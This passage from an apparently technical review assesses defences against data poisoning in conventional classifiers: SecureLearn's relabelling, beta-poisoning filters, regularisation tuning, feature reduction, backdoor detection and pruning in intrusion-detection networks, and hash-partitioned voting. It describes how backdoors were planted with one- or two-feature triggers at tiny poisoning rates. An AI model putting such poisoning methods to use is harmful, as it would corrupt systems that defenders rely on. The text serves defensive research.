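| Naive Bayes | 77.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

SecureLearn's five-point advantage with forests could be useful. With the other two classifiers, its advantage over neighbour relabelling is under two points, and the thesis gives only one value per setting, without reporting how much the results vary by chance.

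### Did the behavioural findings contribute?

No experiment in the thesis isolates how much the behavioural findings contributed to the defence. SecureLearn differs from the 2018 relabelling method in its number of neighbours, voting threshold, outlier rule and extra training examples, and any of these could account for its higher recall. Paracha chose the settings without using the behavioural experiments, taking the seven neighbours, the limit of three standard deviations and the change of 0.01 from other publications, and finding the 40% threshold by trying values between 30% and 60%. The behavioural experiments did determine the range of poisoning rates in the tests.

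The results for adversarial training don't answer this question. They use the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. For forests on USPS under the outlier attack, this rate fell from 0.09, 0.15 and 0.20 to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.09 at the three poisoning rates. The lower values correspond to a precision of 96%, 92% and 91%, almost the same as the recall in the sanitisation table (95%, 91% and 90%). Either both tables describe the complete defence, or adversarial training added very little to sanitisation. A better test would replace the importance scores with random numbers and train again. For data without negative values, the printed formula implies that this replacement would change nothing.

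Paracha proposed a new kind of adversarial training because, in the skin-lesion experiment, the neural network withstood the outlier attack much better than the support vector machine and the forest did. But in the thesis's experiment on network traffic in a recycling plant, apparently run without adversarial training, the neural network also lost less accuracy than the support vector machine at ρ = 20% (2.9% compared with 6.6%). The neural network may therefore have been more resistant to this attack even without adversarial training.

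The thesis also describes SecureLearn as the first defence against all types of data poisoning. *De-Pois* (2021) had already proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the type of attack. It uses a second model trained on data meant to resemble the clean set. Paracha's tests cover only false labels, and the thesis leaves backdoors to future work.

### Filters designed for one attack

A diagnosis can be very useful when the attack leaves a known pattern. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends several real examples from one class and gives the result the other class's label. The attack places its poison where the first class is densest, so the poison points lie close together near that class's mean. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four filters around this pattern:

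- Proximity flags examples whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- Neighbourhood comparison flags an example if the majority label among the nearest 10% of the data differs from that among the nearest 20%.
- Clustering groups the examples of one class by their distance from the other class's mean, and flags the nearest group.
- Mean distance flags examples of one class that lie within a fixed distance of the other class's mean.

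The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 20%. The proximity and mean-distance filters found all the poison and flagged no clean examples. Clustering was perfect on MNIST and had 95% precision on CIFAR-10. Neighbourhood comparison found nearly all the poison, but its precision was only 55% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST results imply that it would have discarded about 21% of the clean images. Many of its false alarms were near the decision boundary.

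The perfect scores depended on choosing the best distance thresholds, which required knowing which examples were poison. Detection got worse when the thresholds were outside a fairly narrow range. To use the clustering and mean-distance filters, a defender must also know which class the poison imitates. Gulciftci and Gursoy measured only detection, so they don't report how accurate a classifier trained on the filtered data would be.

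The proximity filter removes crowded points, so it complements the nearest-neighbour filter, which removed isolated points and which Koh and colleagues defeated by clumping their poison. An attacker could try to space the poison normally, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave such adaptive attacks to future work. A filter's success also depends on how ordinary label flips are distributed. In *The robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models*, the anomaly filter found 63% of random flips on average, compared with 25% of clustered ones.

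### Adjusting regularisation

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied another option in work published by 2023, which is to retune regularisation as the amount of poison grows. Ridge regression with one feature and no constant shows why the best setting can change. It chooses the slope *w* that minimises the average squared error plus λ*w*². Suppose the clean points lie at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 on a line with slope 1, and a share ρ of the training data is poison at (3, 9). Training gives

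*w* = [(1 − ρ) + 27ρ] / [(1 − ρ) + 9ρ + λ]

Without regularisation, the slope is 2.0 at a poisoning rate of ρ = 10%. Setting the regularisation strength λ to 1.8 restores the slope to 1. The best λ is 18ρ, so at ρ = 5% it is 0.9. A fixed λ would therefore correct too much at low poisoning rates and too little at high ones.

Regularisation helps here because the poison makes the slope too steep. If the poison were at (3, 0), the slope would already be too small, and any regularisation would shrink it further. The defender also needs trusted data to choose λ, because validating on data with the same poison would favour a model that fits the poison.

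### Reducing the number of features

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests whether a classifier with fewer features is harder to attack. It uses a malware dataset with 16 classes, more than 260 features and about 11,000 samples, and compares principal component analysis with three ways of selecting features: permutation importance, mutual information with the label, and recursive elimination, which repeatedly retrains the model and drops the least important features.

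They flipped 5% or 15% of the training labels, choosing examples near the boundary of a support vector machine. They also planted a backdoor by adding 0.01 to every second feature in 20% of the training data and changing the labels to the target class. The study included an evasion attack too, which altered only the test data. They measured the benefit with a mitigation score, defined as

(loss from the attack with all features) − (loss with fewer features)

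A positive score means that the attack caused a smaller loss after feature reduction.

| Classifier | Effect on accuracy under label flipping and backdoors |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | All four methods helped |
| Multilayer perceptron | All four helped moderately |
| Decision tree | Small effects, mostly positive |
| Nearest neighbours | Small effects |
| Random forest | Permutation importance helped; mutual information made losses worse |

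Permutation importance was the most consistent method overall, which suggests that measuring how much a classifier uses each feature can help people choose a defence. But many of the largest improvements were in defending against evasion, and no method helped every classifier against every attack.

The score can also be positive when feature reduction makes the model worse. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% with all features, and from 70% to 69% with fewer. The mitigation score is +9 points, although feature reduction makes the attacked model 11 points less accurate. Meymani and Razavi-Far acknowledge that the score measures relative robustness, so readers need the final accuracy as well.

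Attackers can target feature selection itself. Three of the four methods use the training labels, which the attacker has corrupted. Paudice and colleagues cite earlier attacks that degraded classifiers with built-in feature selection.

### Finding a backdoor and repairing the model

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of a diagnosis in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. They planted backdoors in a neural network with five hidden layers that classifies network traffic using about 80 features. The triggers were changes to one or two features, such as the duration of a connection. When the trigger changed two timing features and 0.005% of records were poisoned, or 50 per million, the backdoor succeeded every time for two of the four types of attack traffic. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

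Their method first tests each feature separately to find the smallest change that makes the model classify a set share of malicious traffic, such as 80%, as benign. The change can shift the feature's value or replace it with either a fixed value or one drawn from benign traffic.

This search alone is a poor guide, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the rate of backward packets, the search ranked that feature 21st. They therefore ran the same search on a baseline network with the same architecture, trained on a small set of trusted data. For each feature, they compared the two networks' smallest successful changes and their highest success rates. They divided each of these differences by the largest one found for any feature, giving *a* and *b*, and calculated

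score = (*a* + *b* + √(*a*² + *b*²)) / 3

The packet-rate feature now ranked first, with a score of 0.986. In another model, the poisoned feature was connection duration, which scored 1.070, while the next feature scored 0.667. But when Spelter and colleagues poisoned the total time between backward packets, that feature came second with 0.889, behind an untouched feature with 0.914. This result doesn't match their claim that poisoned features consistently scored well above the others. The ranking would still have given an analyst a short list of features to investigate.

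The score can't show whether a model is poisoned. Dividing every difference by the largest one means that some feature always has *a* = 1 and scores at least 0.667, even if both networks are clean and differ only by chance. Comparing several clean networks with the baseline would show how large the differences normally are before this division.

Once Spelter and colleagues have identified a likely trigger, they propose either removing matching training examples and retraining, or repairing the network directly. They report results only for the repair. They compare each neuron's activation on clean and triggered inputs, then disable the neurons most involved in the backdoor, one after another, and train the network a little further on new, clean data. The table gives the attack success rate for one type of attack traffic, in which an intruder tries many passwords.

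| Poisoned records per million | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 500 | 100% | 1% |

The repair nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. The exception was at 50 records per million, the lowest rate at which the original attack always succeeded. Spelter and colleagues don't explain why this rate would make the backdoor harder to remove, and the result may come from a single bad run.

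This is better evidence for using a model's internals than the SecureLearn results, because the activations determine which neurons to disable. It still does not show how much the diagnosis contributed. Further training on clean data might have weakened the backdoor without any pruning, and pruning random neurons would have been a useful comparison. The experiments also cover only one dataset and one kind of network.

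### The cost to honest examples

A defence can remove or relabel useful data along with the poison. Suppose four benign connections from a new backup program lie among hundreds of port scans. Each has at most three benign neighbours, so relabelling with *k* = 7 turns all four into malicious examples. With five such connections close together, each would have four benign neighbours and keep its label. The rule can't distinguish a small group of correctly labelled connections from a few flipped labels, because both appear as a few benign labels among many malicious ones.

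Nearest neighbours with a large *k* has a similar problem. With two classes and *k* = 15, a class needs eight votes to win, so a kind of benign traffic with only seven training examples is always classified as malicious if all the other connections nearby are malicious. Strong regularisation can also shrink all the weights of a logistic regression to zero, leaving only the constant, so that the model assigns every input to the more common class.

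The small drops in clean accuracy in these studies may therefore hide serious losses for a few groups. A defender should measure recall for each class and for known small groups, and have someone check rare examples before discarding them. SecureLearn's relabelling is automatic, and Paracha acknowledges that it may not distinguish unusual but harmless network traffic from poison.

### Voting without a diagnosis

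Some defences limit the effect of poison without trying to find it. One divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash, which turns an example's features into a number in a fixed way, can assign each example to a part. An added or relabelled example then affects only one model.

Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a connection is malicious. Each poison example can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. An attacker would need at least 15 examples to produce a tie and 16 to reverse the result. These minimums hold for any kind of model and any placement of the poison. If the attacker alters an existing example's features, the example may move to another part of the training data and affect two models, so eight altered examples might be enough to reverse the result.

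The guarantee depends on the number of poison examples, not their share. With 8,000 training examples and ρ = 10%, there are 800 poison examples, enough to put many in every model's training data. If they are random flips, each part of the training set has about the same poisoning rate as the whole, and voting corrects only the mistakes that differ between models.

Dividing the data also makes rare classes harder to learn. With 8,000 examples, each of the 50 models trains on only about 160. If a class has 20 examples in total, about two thirds of the models will have none of them and can't learn to recognise it.

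Laishram and Phoha object to older ensemble defences because training 3 to 50 classifiers takes a lot of computation. This is less of a problem here, since each model trains on a fiftieth of the data.

Anisetti and colleagues applied hash-based division to random forests. Khalifa University describes later work by the same group that reintroduces diagnosis, using how risky each example looks to decide which model should train on it. If 30 poison examples fall at random among 50 parts, they reach about 23 models on average. If the assessment identified all 30 and sent them to the same five models, they could change at most five votes. Diagnosis could therefore improve the defence without being its only protection, because poison that looks safe would still be subject to an ordinary vote, provided each example is assigned independently of the others.
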